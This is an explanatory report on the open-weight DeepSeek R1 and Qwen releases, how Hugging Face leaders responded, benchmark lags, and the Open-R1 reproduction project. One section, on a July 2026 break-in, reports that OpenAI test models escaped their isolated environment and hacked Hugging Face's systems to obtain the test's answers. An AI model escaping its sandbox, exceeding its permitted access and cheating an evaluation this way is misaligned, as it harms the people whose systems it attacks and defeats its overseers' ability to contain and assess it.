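# How Hugging Face and the open-source machine learning community received DeepSeek and Qwen

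## What did DeepSeek and Qwen release, and what does "open" mean here?

DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team are Chinese developers of large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Both let anyone download many of their models for free, mostly through Hugging Face, an American company whose website is the main public library of machine learning models. DeepSeek's R1 model, released on 20 January 2025, was received unusually warmly there. Prominent people in the field praised it, and many developers downloaded it and built on it. By the end of the month, Hugging Face's own engineers had also started a project, Open-R1, to rebuild the parts that DeepSeek had not published. Most people still called the release "open", which for both labs roughly means that the models are free to use but much of the training is kept private.

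### Hugging Face and the Hub

Clément Delangue, Julien Chaumond and Thomas Wolf founded Hugging Face in New York in 2016 to make a chatbot app for teenagers. After publishing the model behind the app, they turned the company into a platform for other people's machine learning work. Its website, the Hub, stores models, datasets and small demonstration apps, which anyone can upload or download. The company also writes free software libraries. The best known, Transformers, lets a programmer load and run a model from the Hub in a few lines of code.

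Public hosting on Hugging Face is free. The company earns its money from paid accounts, mainly for companies that want private storage and access controls, and from renting out computers to run models. Its revenue in 2025 was $150 million. Strong free models bring people to the Hub, so Hugging Face has a commercial interest in them, though its enthusiasm may be sincere.

More than 18 million people use Hugging Face to share over 3 million models and 500,000 datasets, according to *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026). Jensen Huang's chipmaker, Nvidia, agreed in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. The deal should close in the first half of 2027, according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face* (2026). Huang promised that the Hub would keep supporting open models "from every model builder", which, taken literally, includes the Chinese labs.

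### What the two labs published

DeepSeek is a Hangzhou startup that grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, which funds it. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford policy brief (Meinhardt, Nong et al., 2025), describes it as a lab with no cloud business of its own that concentrates on one flagship model at a time. One of these flagships was R1, a reasoning model, which writes out its working (called a reasoning trace) before it answers.

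The main part of the release was R1's weights, or parameters, the 671 billion numbers that the model learned in training and that are enough to run or modify it. The model uses only about 37 billion of them to process a given word or word fragment, which keeps running costs down. DeepSeek put the weights on the Hub along with those of R1-Zero, a more experimental related model, and posted a technical report within two days. It also released smaller models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, which it had made by training existing Qwen models and Meta's Llama models on text generated by R1.

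DeepSeek released all of R1's weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute them, commercially or otherwise. This was new for DeepSeek. Its previous big model, V3, had come out less than a month earlier and, as Meinhardt and colleagues point out, came with limits on redistribution and large-scale commercial use.

Qwen comes from Alibaba Cloud, the cloud computing arm of the Chinese e-commerce group, and its releases follow a quite different pattern from DeepSeek's. The first Qwen model appeared in April 2023, and new generations have followed, each in many sizes. Qwen3, from April 2025, comprised eight language models ranging from 0.6 billion parameters, small enough for a phone, to 235 billion, with further versions for images, audio, code and mathematics. The accompanying paper, *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025), came out two weeks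 later. Developers have tended to use the models as components, and Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* (2026) attributes Qwen's influence to this repeated reuse rather than to any single version.

Most Qwen models carry the Apache 2.0 licence, which is about as permissive as MIT and adds an explicit grant of patent rights. Alibaba released some models under more restrictive terms, including the 3-billion-parameter and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 in 2024.

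The larger exception is Alibaba's top line, "Max", which began in January 2025 and for a year and a half was available only through the company's own services. Qwen3.7-Max, a 2026 flagship, was still closed, according to *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. In August 2026, Alibaba released the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, a model with 2.4 trillion parameters and the first Max model that could be downloaded. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, also from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the public weights handled only text, while the paid version also took images and video. The custom licence required some large businesses to negotiate separate terms, and there was no technical report at the time.

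On 16 November 2026, Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max without releasing its weights. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) described this as a departure from earlier Qwen flagships. Within the Max line, however, only Qwen3.8-Max had open weights, so the closed release was closer to a return to Alibaba's usual practice. Alibaba promised smaller versions soon, according to *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026), a Bloomberg story carried by Deccan Chronicle. Eighteen days later, it released Qwen4-35B-A3B under Apache 2.0, with 35 billion parameters, about a seventieth as many as Qwen4-Max. Hugging Face staff welcomed the model the same day in a blog post, *Welcome Qwen 4* (merve and Yakefu, 2026).

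### One model with two parents

Alongside R1, DeepSeek released a small model called DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which illustrates most of the terms needed for the rest of this report. Its name shows which models it came from and is easiest to understand starting with "R1".

R1 started as DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model that had learned to continue text and had no special training in reasoning. DeepSeek turned it into a reasoner with reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model produces answers and training adjusts it towards those that earn a reward. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the technical report in its revised version, sets out the procedure for R1-Zero, the simpler sister model. For each question the model writes 16 answers. A program, with no human judge and no second AI model, scores each one: it checks whether the final result is correct (for a maths problem by comparing it with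 the known solution, for a coding problem by running tests) and whether the working sits between the right markers. Each answer's score $r_i$ then becomes an "advantage", which measures how much better it did than the other answers to the same question:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

If 4 of the 16 answers are right, and we leave out the points for format, the mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer then gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the model more likely to write text like the right answers and less likely to write text like the wrong ones. A cap limits how far one update can push the model, and a penalty discourages it from drifting too far from an earlier copy of itself. If all 16 answers are right, or all are wrong, their scores are equal and the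 model learns nothing from comparing them.

R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps. DeepSeek gave it no worked solutions during this stage. But its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so for R1 DeepSeek added several thousand examples of readable reasoning, a reward for staying in one language, and further rounds of training on general tasks.

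The "Distill" in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B refers to distillation, training a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one. R1 generated reasoning traces and answers, and DeepSeek trained a Qwen2.5 model with about 7 billion parameters to produce similar text. The Qwen model is the base model, in the sense that the distilled model was made from it, and the distilled model is its derivative. People also make derivatives by fine-tuning a model on their own data, attaching a small set of extra weights (an adapter), compressing a model to fit on cheaper hardware, or merging several models.

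So a model with DeepSeek's name on it is derived from Qwen, which matters a good deal when counting derivatives. To make it, DeepSeek needed Qwen's weights but only text from R1. A closed model also gives its users text, but its operator may hide the reasoning trace, which R1 shows in full, or forbid using the text to train other models.

### The layers of openness

Meinhardt and colleagues describe openness as a gradient, from models that nobody outside the developer can access to models anyone can download. To compare particular releases, it helps to divide this gradient into levels based on what an outsider can do.

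When a model is available only through an interface, users send text to the developer's computers and get text back, and the developer can change the model, raise the price or switch it off. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone with adequate hardware can run the model privately and alter it, and nobody can recall the copies. In a technical report, the developer explains how it made the model, in as much detail as it likes; DeepSeek's includes settings such as the learning rate and the number of answers per question. Training code provides the procedure itself rather than a description. Training data are the hardest to get. With the data and the code, another lab can repeat the training, or change one ingredient and see what happens. It can also check whether benchmark questions were in the training data.

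Very few capable models reach that last layer. One series that does is Olmo, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the paper on the second generation, lists the public releases as the weights, full training data, code, training logs and thousands of intermediate model snapshots. It classes Qwen 2.5 among "open-weight only" models. OSAI Index's *DeepSeek R1*, an entry in a European database of AI openness, assesses R1 layer by layer and records open weights and a paper, but no training code or published data.

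| Model | Use through an interface | Weights | Technical report | Training code | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic, a closed US frontier model) | Yes | No | Test results and safety findings, no full training recipe | No | No |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | Yes (MIT) | Yes | No | No |
| Qwen3 | Yes | Yes (Apache 2.0) | Yes | No | No |
| OLMo 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

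Meinhardt and colleagues at Stanford list "code" among the open parts of both R1 and Qwen3, but the OSAI Index found no code in R1's repository. They probably meant the code for running a model, which is public but doesn't help much in training one.

Labs also do not always release these layers in order. Qwen3.8-Max had public weights and no report, so outsiders could run it but knew less about how it was made than they did about R1.

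At moderate sizes, full openness comes with somewhat lower performance. *Olmo 3* (2025), on the next generation of Ai2's models, reports that the 32-billion-parameter base model came within a few points of strong open-weight models on mathematics and code, and that the 7-billion version trailed only the strongest models of its size on those tasks, including Qwen. No Olmo model is as large as R1, so the comparison cannot show how full openness would affect DeepSeek's performance. Full openness also takes more storage. In August 2026 Hugging Face roughly tripled Ai2's space on the Hub to nearly two petabytes, according to Ai2 (2026), because the institute publishes its datasets and intermediate snapshots along with the finished weights.

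### The quarrel over "open source"

In software, "open source" has a settled meaning. The human-readable code is public, under a licence that lets anyone use, study, change and share it. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that has maintained that definition since 1998, published one for AI in October 2024. It requires the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. As a compromise, it does not require the data themselves. Meinhardt and colleagues note a common view that "true" open-source AI must include the training data as well as the code.

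Many others call any model with downloadable weights open source. *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem*, written by Hugging Face's own staff, uses the term for the Chinese models throughout. There is a reasonable case for this usage. Programmers change software by editing its source code, but they change a language model by adjusting its weights, so weights under a permissive licence give people the freedom to use, modify and share the model. For example, DeepSeek could rework a Qwen model into DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B without seeing any of Qwen's training data.

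Open weights do not give people the freedom to study how a model was made. They resemble a compiled program, which people can run and even patch without seeing how its author built it. For example, users cannot check how much of the distilled model's skill at competition mathematics comes from R1's traces and how much comes from problems already in Qwen's training data, because Alibaba has not published that data.

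The Open Source Initiative approves both MIT and Apache 2.0 as open-source licences, so a lab can truthfully announce an open-source licence for a model that fails the Initiative's definition of open-source AI. R1 is one such model. It was released without its training code, and OSAI Index found no information about its base model's training text except DeepSeek's statement that it amounted to 14.8 trillion tokens (words or word fragments) in Chinese and English. The accurate term for R1 and the downloadable Qwen models is "open-weight", while "fully open" applies to releases like Olmo.

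## What did Clem Delangue and Yann LeCun say, and how well have their claims held up?

Two of the most quoted people on DeepSeek's success were Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, and Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then Meta's chief AI scientist. Both credited it to openness. They were largely right that open-weight models would become strong and that China would lead in making them. LeCun's bolder claim, that such models were overtaking closed ones, was not true in January 2025 and is still not true at the end of 2026, although open models are only months behind.

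### Delangue's warnings, 2024 to 2026

In December 2024, before R1 was released, Delangue said on a French podcast that he was "a little worried" that the top open models were increasingly coming from China, according to TechCrunch's *Hugging Face CEO has concerns about Chinese open source AI models*. He said a chatbot built on a Chinese model would answer a question about Tiananmen differently from one developed in France or the US. More broadly, he feared that a country far ahead in AI could spread its cultural views through it, according to ITdaily's *Hugging Face concerned about 'censored' Chinese open source models*. He wanted many countries to have the technology.

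After R1, Delangue talked more about how to compete. "The best way to compete is to share code", he told the New York Times in January 2025, in a passage reproduced in Open Source Ecology's *Open AI*. By June he was making the argument in economic terms. TBPN Digest's *Hugging Face CEO Clément Delangue on hitting 10M developers* (2025) summarises him as saying that American labs each pay separately for the same expensive training, while Chinese labs such as DeepSeek in effect split the cost by releasing their results. In September 2025 the Chinese food delivery company Meituan presented an open model with 560 billion parameters. Delangue responded that America's AI leaders should get together and share the science behind their models, Zuhair reports in *The U.S. Will Be 'Cooked' in the AI Industry*.

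On 3 August 2026 he went further, telling CNBC that Chinese developers were "clearly dominating on open models" and that he "wouldn't be surprised" if they led at the frontier by the end of 2026 or 2027. Quartz reports that he attributed this to Chinese labs sharing knowledge while American labs were "building in silos". He also cited Chinese models' 41% share of downloads from the Hub, according to The Next Web's *American models broke into Hugging Face*.

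Delangue's remedy stayed the same, but he used China differently to argue for it. In 2024 he mainly presented a Chinese lead as a danger, and by 2026 he mainly used it to show American labs what they were doing wrong. He was also imprecise about what labs should share. He spoke of code in January 2025 and of science that September, while his download figures are for models. DeepSeek was open with its models and fairly open with its science, but it published no training code for R1.

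### The break-in of July 2026

About three weeks before the CNBC interview, Hugging Face had needed an open-weight model in an emergency. OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks and had reduced their usual refusals for the test. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. According to OpenAI (2026), the models escaped their isolated test environment onto the internet, worked out that Hugging Face might hold the test's answers, and broke into its systems to get them.

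Hugging Face's staff detected the intrusion before they knew who was behind it. To analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions, they first tried leading commercial models through the providers' interfaces. The providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the records were full of real attack commands and the filters could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai (also called Zhipu), on their own machines. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), this let them do in hours what would usually take days. Hugging Face did not name the commercial models, but The Next Web identified them as American.

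This is good evidence for the value of a model that people can run themselves. Because the company had the weights, nobody could refuse its request, and neither the attackers' data nor the stolen credentials left the company. An American open-weight model of similar ability would have worked just as well. The staff also didn't need to know how Z.ai had trained GLM, so the episode provides little evidence about scientific openness, although Delangue took it as proof that AI safety will be solved "in the open, collaboratively".

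A closed provider can also remove part of the obstacle. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives vetted security teams wider access to its models, but Hugging Face would still have to send the sensitive records to OpenAI's computers. Hugging Face itself wrote that the case was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

Critics of open weights object to the same property that helped here. Dario Amodei, the head of the closed lab Anthropic, told a US Senate committee in July 2023 that a company running its own model can monitor users and cut them off, but loses all control once it releases the model. 观察者网's *图灵奖得主锐评Anthropic掌门人* (2026), an article from a Chinese news site, reports that LeCun reposted a video of this testimony in November 2026 and accused Amodei of exaggerating the dangers of AI to get open models outlawed. In the passage the article quotes,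 Amodei warned about the loss of control but did not propose a ban.

Delangue's answer to this worry is to regulate the products built on models. He compares weights to steel and applications to cars: "We don't regulate steel, we crash-test cars." This works well for products like hiring tools, which companies sell and regulators can inspect. It works less well for cyberattacks, because an attacker can run the weights privately and never sell anything.

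### Does sharing explain China's progress?

Chinese labs do build on each other's published work. DeepSeek made small versions of R1 out of Qwen models, and Moonshot, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, based the architecture of Kimi K2 closely on DeepSeek-V3's. They also get a lot out of limited computing power. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that Moonshot used less than a tenth as much computation to train Kimi K2.5 as OpenAI used for GPT-5, though it calls the GPT-5 figure speculative. Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on Epoch's index of general capability, and GPT-5 scored 150. Kimi K2.5 came out almost six months later, so some of the difference in computation may reflect progress across the field.

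It is harder to see why sharing would give Chinese labs an advantage over American ones. Engineers at OpenAI can read DeepSeek's papers as easily as engineers at Alibaba can, and they don't have to publish anything in return. If published work were all that mattered, a lab that read everything and published nothing would do best. Researchers in both countries already use each other's work. According to The Deep View's *Chinese open-source AI draws U.S. demand* (2026), WIRED examined more than 5,000 papers from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and found that Meta's Llama played a key part in over 100 papers from Chinese institutions and Qwen featured in over 60 by US authors.

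Such a lab would miss some benefits of sharing. LeCun argues that open source attracts the best scientists, according to French Tech Journal. Delangue's point about duplicated costs also has some merit, because American labs that keep their failed experiments secret will repeat each other's mistakes. These are reasons to expect Chinese labs to catch up cheaply, but they don't show that sharing would put those labs ahead of competitors who can use the same papers and also have secrets of their own.

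A rival explanation is that Chinese labs learn from closed American models through distillation. In January 2025 OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen some evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models, which OpenAI's terms forbid. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed only about 150,000 of those exchanges, or about 1%, to DeepSeek.

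DeepSeek replied in its revised R1 report that it had not deliberately trained the base model on OpenAI's outputs, although the web pages it used contained some text written by OpenAI's models. Copying is also a poor explanation for R1's reasoning. OpenAI hid the full reasoning traces of o1, its reasoning model at the time, and R1-Zero improved through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Outsiders cannot determine how much OpenAI's outputs contributed to the base model, because DeepSeek has not published the training data.

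Substantial distillation would make Delangue's argument much weaker, because capabilities would be spreading beyond the "silos". Chinese progress would depend partly on American labs continuing to build better models to learn from, and Chinese labs would find it easier to catch up than to overtake.

China has other advantages that have little to do with publishing. Many Chinese scientists have returned from the West, drawn by high pay and put off by how Chinese researchers are treated abroad, according to Ynet's *China narrows AI gap as Western tech leaders sound alarm at Davos* (2026). They join a system with close ties between universities, industry and the military. Ya-Qin Zhang, who heads an AI institute at Tsinghua University, credits open models along with strong government support and electricity at about half the American price. Zhang also says that most fundamental breakthroughs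 still come from the US, according to 钛媒体's *张亚勤：开源与"词元经济学"驱动，中国AI出口优势显现* (2026).

Delangue also has money at stake, both in Hugging Face's ordinary business and in its sale to Nvidia, agreed a month after the CNBC interview. Forlini (2026) writes in *Hugging Face goes from a 'scrappy' startup named after an emoji* that Nvidia sees open-weight models as a core source of future revenue because several of its large customers among the closed labs are designing their own chips. Nvidia's Jensen Huang had already urged Washington in July not to ban Chinese open models (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Delangue's financial interests are a reason to check his claims, though they don't make the claims false. They give him no particular reason to favour China, since Hugging Face would profit just as much from strong American open models.

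Sharing has probably helped Chinese labs catch up with less money and fewer chips. But nobody has separated its effect from those of distillation, talent and state support, so Delangue's claim that sharing explains the Chinese advance goes beyond the evidence.

### LeCun's three claims

On 24 January 2025, LeCun addressed a post to people who had concluded from DeepSeek's results that China was surpassing the US. He wrote that the correct reading was "Open source models are surpassing proprietary ones." He added that DeepSeek had built on open work such as PyTorch and Llama, and that everyone could benefit from DeepSeek's work. Llama and PyTorch, a software library for training neural networks, both came from Meta, so LeCun was also giving his employer some of the credit. *Bluesky Thread* (Kellogg, 2025) contains the full post.

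LeCun was mostly right that DeepSeek built on PyTorch and Llama. It used PyTorch, as most of the field does, and its first general language model largely followed Llama's design. But R1 was trained from DeepSeek's own V3-Base, and only two of the smaller distilled models released with it were built from Llama's weights.

LeCun's claim that everyone can profit is true for people who want to use or adapt R1, but less true for researchers who want to repeat its training. He called the work "published and open source", which obscures this difference.

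"Surpassing" was too strong. DeepSeek's original report compared R1 with the full version of o1, using OpenAI's published results for o1:

| Test | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics problems) | 97.3% | 96.4% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 49.2% | 48.9% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 71.5% | 75.7% |
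| MMLU (general knowledge) | 90.8% | 91.8% |

This is roughly a draw. The AIME has 30 questions, so R1's lead there is less than a fifth of one question, while its deficit in science is larger. OpenAI had also reached this level first. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculates that R1 was 130 days behind the closed frontier at release. OpenAI had released an early version of o1 exactly 130 days before R1, on 12 September 2024. By the time of LeCun's post, OpenAI had already announced o1's successor, o3, though the public could not use it until April 2025.

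In a Chinese version of LeCun's remark, which 观察者网 repeats, open source is "catching up with" closed source. That wording would have been accurate. R1 was impressive because it came so close to a leading closed model and because anyone could download its weights.

LeCun's later remarks were more about who makes the open models. At Davos in January 2026, after leaving Meta, he said the best ones came from China, according to AI-RADAR's *LeCun and the Rise of Chinese Open Source Models*. In an interview there, he also complained that corporate secrecy was strangling open research, according to Stellar Moments' *Yann LeCun* (2026). His remark about China was a shift from his post a year earlier, in which he told people not to read DeepSeek's success as a story about China.

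By July 2026 LeCun saw "no credible provider of open AI platforms from the West anymore", as quoted in French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE*. He was promoting an alternative, Project Tapestry, in which many countries would train an open model together without handing over their data. He shares Delangue's earlier worry about censorship, and has said people need models "not preconditioned to conform to the political views of the Chinese government".

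His judgement holds for the best open-weight models, but Western companies still release open-weight models too. Google released the weights of Gemma 4 in April 2026, and Amazon released those of its Ergo model on 1 December. By Raschka's measure, Ergo was about three months behind the leading Chinese model.

### The gap at the end of 2026

On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Raschka measures an open model's lag from the first day a publicly available closed model reached the same score on an index of general ability. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The lag was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out in November, and it grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model.

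Other researchers measure the gap differently. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, while *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Epoch AI's Barry, covers only cybersecurity. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of tasks that models can complete. The forum post *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks and separates those with public questions from those with private ones.

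| Source | Basis of comparison | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability, 3 December 2026 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks, September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Barry | Cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

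The gap between scores on public and private benchmarks is most worrying for open models. It may exist because their developers tune them more heavily towards well-known tests, or because test questions have slipped into the training data.

These measures also differ on the trend. The forum post found the gap was smallest around R1's release. By Raschka's method, R1 was further behind than both Meta's Llama 3.1, which was 71 days behind in 2024, and this year's Kimi models. So R1 may not have been the high point for open models that it seemed at the time.

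The figures all leave out the closed labs' unreleased models. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private, and OpenAI's prototype involved in the July break-in was stronger than its public models. The gap between the labs is therefore probably larger than the gap between their released models.

Delangue thinks the comparison is unfair in the other direction. He told Turing Post that comparing open weights to a closed service is like comparing an engine to a car, because the service may include tools and several models working together. This is a reasonable point about measuring models, but it matters less to a customer choosing what to use, and his own prediction about the frontier relies on the same kind of comparison.

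No Chinese model leads Raschka's index with less than a month of 2026 left, so the earlier of Delangue's two dates will probably pass without a Chinese lead. The later one is still possible. Mozilla estimates that the length of tasks models can handle doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates held, open models would catch up in about eleven months, or around August 2027. But Mozilla's example of a closed model, Claude Opus 4.6, dates from February 2026, and much stronger closed models have come out since.

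Nathan Lambert, a researcher who follows open models closely, doubts that they will inevitably catch up with closed ones. Lambert wrote in Interconnects that closed labs keep making new and more valuable tasks possible, which leaves open models in "perpetual catch-up". In *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026), Lambert argues that the long-run outcome depends more on economics than on ability, and expects open models to gain ground in repetitive, automated work, where a cheap model that is good enough can replace the best one.

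## What did DeepSeek leave out of R1, and how much did Open-R1 rebuild?

DeepSeek published R1's weights and described how it had trained the model, but did not release the training data or code. Hugging Face's Open-R1 project set out to rebuild both. By May 2025 it had produced a public dataset of R1's reasoning and a small model that performed about as well as the one DeepSeek had trained the same way. It has not announced a rebuild of the reinforcement learning that produced R1 itself, although other groups have openly done similar training. Later in 2025, DeepSeek published many of the missing details, mostly as descriptions and settings, but no runnable training code.

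### The gaps in January 2025

Hugging Face's engineers announced the project about a week after R1 came out. In the launch post, *Open-R1*, they called R1 "an amazing boon for the community" and praised its detailed technical report, but they could not tell how DeepSeek had assembled its reasoning data. Without the training code, they also did not know which settings work best, or how these vary by type and size of model. They wanted to know how computing power and data trade off when training a reasoning model.

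They wrote that making a powerful reasoning model was now "very simple" for anyone with a capable base model and good data. That is a big condition, since DeepSeek did not release R1's data.

Open-R1's plan had three steps. The first was to reproduce DeepSeek's small distilled models by collecting reasoning traces from R1 and training small models on them. The second was to repeat the pure RL that had produced R1-Zero, which would need large new sets of problems. The third was to run the whole sequence, from a base model through training on worked examples to RL. Only the second and third steps repeat R1's own training, since the first trains on text from the finished R1.

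### Step 1: copying the small models

DeepSeek had trained its distilled models on about 600,000 reasoning examples and 200,000 others, none of which it released at the time. Hugging Face could generate its own examples because it had R1's weights. According to the February update to Hugging Face's *Open R1* (2025), its engineers ran R1 on 512 of the company's H100s, Nvidia's data-centre chips. They had R1 answer 400,000 problems from a public collection of mathematics questions twice each, producing 800,000 traces in a few days.

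A program then compared R1's final answers with the known solutions and found at least one correct answer for 55% of the problems. It rejected some correct answers because of odd formatting, so the engineers had a Llama model re-check part of the rejected set and recovered 28,000 problems. The resulting dataset, OpenR1-Math-220k, has about 220,000 problems.

The next dataset, CodeForces-CoTs, contains nearly 100,000 of R1's solutions to about 10,000 competitive programming problems. The March update to Hugging Face's *Open R1* (2025) describes two models trained on it, OlympicCoder-7B and OlympicCoder-32B, both based on Qwen's coding models. On problems from the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, the larger model outscored R1 under the contest's limit of 50 submissions per problem, though no model reached the bronze medal threshold. Specialising in this kind of problem probably helped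 OlympicCoder-32B.

The engineers also tested how much filtering matters, which DeepSeek had not explained. They trained a Qwen model on six versions of a 200,000-sample mathematics set. Early in training, the model scored 72% on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, with the most strictly filtered version and 61% with the unfiltered one. The gap then shrank, and the unfiltered set stayed competitive despite its wrong answers.

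In May 2025 Hugging Face released Mixture-of-Thoughts, 350,000 checked traces covering mathematics, code and science, and used it to train OpenR1-Distill-7B. This model started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, as DeepSeek's own 7B distilled model had. Hugging Face's *OpenR1-Distill-7B*, the page for the model on the Hub, compares the two under the same test conditions:

| Test | OpenR1-Distill-7B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
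|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 52.7% | 51.3% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics problems) | 89.0% | 93.5% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 52.8% | 52.4% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 39.4% | 37.4% |

Hugging Face's copy matches or slightly beats DeepSeek's model on three tests but is clearly behind on MATH-500, where each score is based on 2,000 answers, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Hugging Face got this close with less than half as many training examples as DeepSeek used, so DeepSeek's private dataset probably contained nothing special that a small model needs.

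This confirms DeepSeek's claim that small models can learn to reason from R1's text alone. Hugging Face could have distilled R1 just as well if DeepSeek had trained it in some entirely different way, so the result does not confirm DeepSeek's account of how R1 itself learned to reason.

### One model, four scores

Comparing these models is harder than the table suggests. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B has at least four published scores on AIME 2024:

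| Published by | Answers per question | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, February 2025 update | Not stated | 43.3% |
| Hugging Face, project repository | 64 | 50.8% |
| Hugging Face, OpenR1-Distill-7B page | 64 | 51.3% |
| DeepSeek | 64 | 55.5% |

The AIME has 30 questions, and 43.3% is exactly 13 of them. The other AIME 2024 scores in the February update are also whole numbers of questions, so Hugging Face probably let each model answer only once. For a model that is right about half the time, the standard error (the typical size of a chance fluctuation) can then be as large as

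$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{30}} \approx 9 \text{ percentage points.}$$

With 64 answers per question it is at most about 1.1 points. Bad luck could therefore explain the 43.3%.

Chance is a poor explanation for the gap between Hugging Face's 50.8% and DeepSeek's 55.5%, which is about three times the standard error of the difference. Hugging Face suggested that DeepSeek had sampled a different number of answers per question, because the original report gave only a range of 4 to 64. But the revised version of *DeepSeek-R1* gives the number for AIME as 64, the same as Hugging Face's. Some other difference, perhaps in the prompt or the software, must be responsible. Hugging Face's AIME scores were lower than DeepSeek's for five of the six distilled models. But DeepSeek doesn't seem to have exaggerated its scores in general, because on GPQA Diamond Hugging Face's scores were higher for five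 of the six.

OpenR1-Distill-7B and DeepSeek's model perform about equally when tested under the same conditions. Comparing scores from different tables is therefore a bad way to judge Open-R1, because it would set OpenR1-Distill-7B's 52.7% against DeepSeek's published 55.5% and make the result look like a small failure.

### What steps 2 and 3 required

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero and R1 with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an RL method that scores each answer against the others in a group of answers to the same question. If a question is easy and three of four answers are right, each right answer gets an advantage of about +0.58 and the wrong one about −1.73, so the mistake counts three times as much as each right answer. PPO, an older method, trains a second model of similar size to predict the reward. GRPO uses the group's mean reward instead, which saves a lot of memory.

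Training then adjusts the model to increase the following quantity, averaged over the group:

$$\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_i\big) - \beta D$$

Here $A_i$ is the answer's advantage, $\rho_i$ is how many times more likely the answer has become since the model wrote it, and $D$ measures how far the model has drifted from an earlier copy. $\varepsilon$ sets the clip, which caps each update. DeepSeek's revised report gives $\varepsilon = 10$ for R1's first RL stage, so the model gains nothing from making a good answer more than 11 times as likely in one round. PPO commonly uses 0.2. DeepSeek writes that the setting "plays a crucial role", because a low value hurts performance and a high one can make training unstable. The original report did not give the value, so anyone attempting step 2 in early 2025 had to guess it.

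Step 2 also needed suitable problems. A model learns nothing from a question it always or never gets right, so Hugging Face added a tool for measuring how often a model solves each problem. Checking the answers was difficult for code. The engineers took seven R1 solutions that had passed every public test and submitted them to the Codeforces website, where all seven failed the full tests. RL on the public tests alone would have rewarded wrong programs. DeepSeek had met the same problem when preparing its own data, so it had an older model write programs that generate new tests, then kept tests that correct solutions passed and faulty ones failed.

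R1-Zero's training run was also large. It generated 512 answers per step for 10,400 steps, over five million in all, and took about eight days on 512 H800 chips. Hugging Face had used the same number of H100s to generate its mathematics data, so the chips alone were not an obvious obstacle. Hugging Face's software was less ready, and in March 2025 its engineers were still working on spreading GRPO across several machines. They had also run out of memory when training a 32-billion-parameter model on long traces, even with 16 machines, and R1 is about 20 times that size.

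In that March update, they wrote that the main pieces for steps 1 and 2 were in place and that they would run GRPO on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. But the last news item in the project's repository, Hugging Face's *Open R1* (2025), is dated 26 May 2025 and reports the completion of step 1. As of May 2026, the repository contained working GRPO code but no announcement that step 2 or 3 was finished, and no explanation of why there wasn't one.

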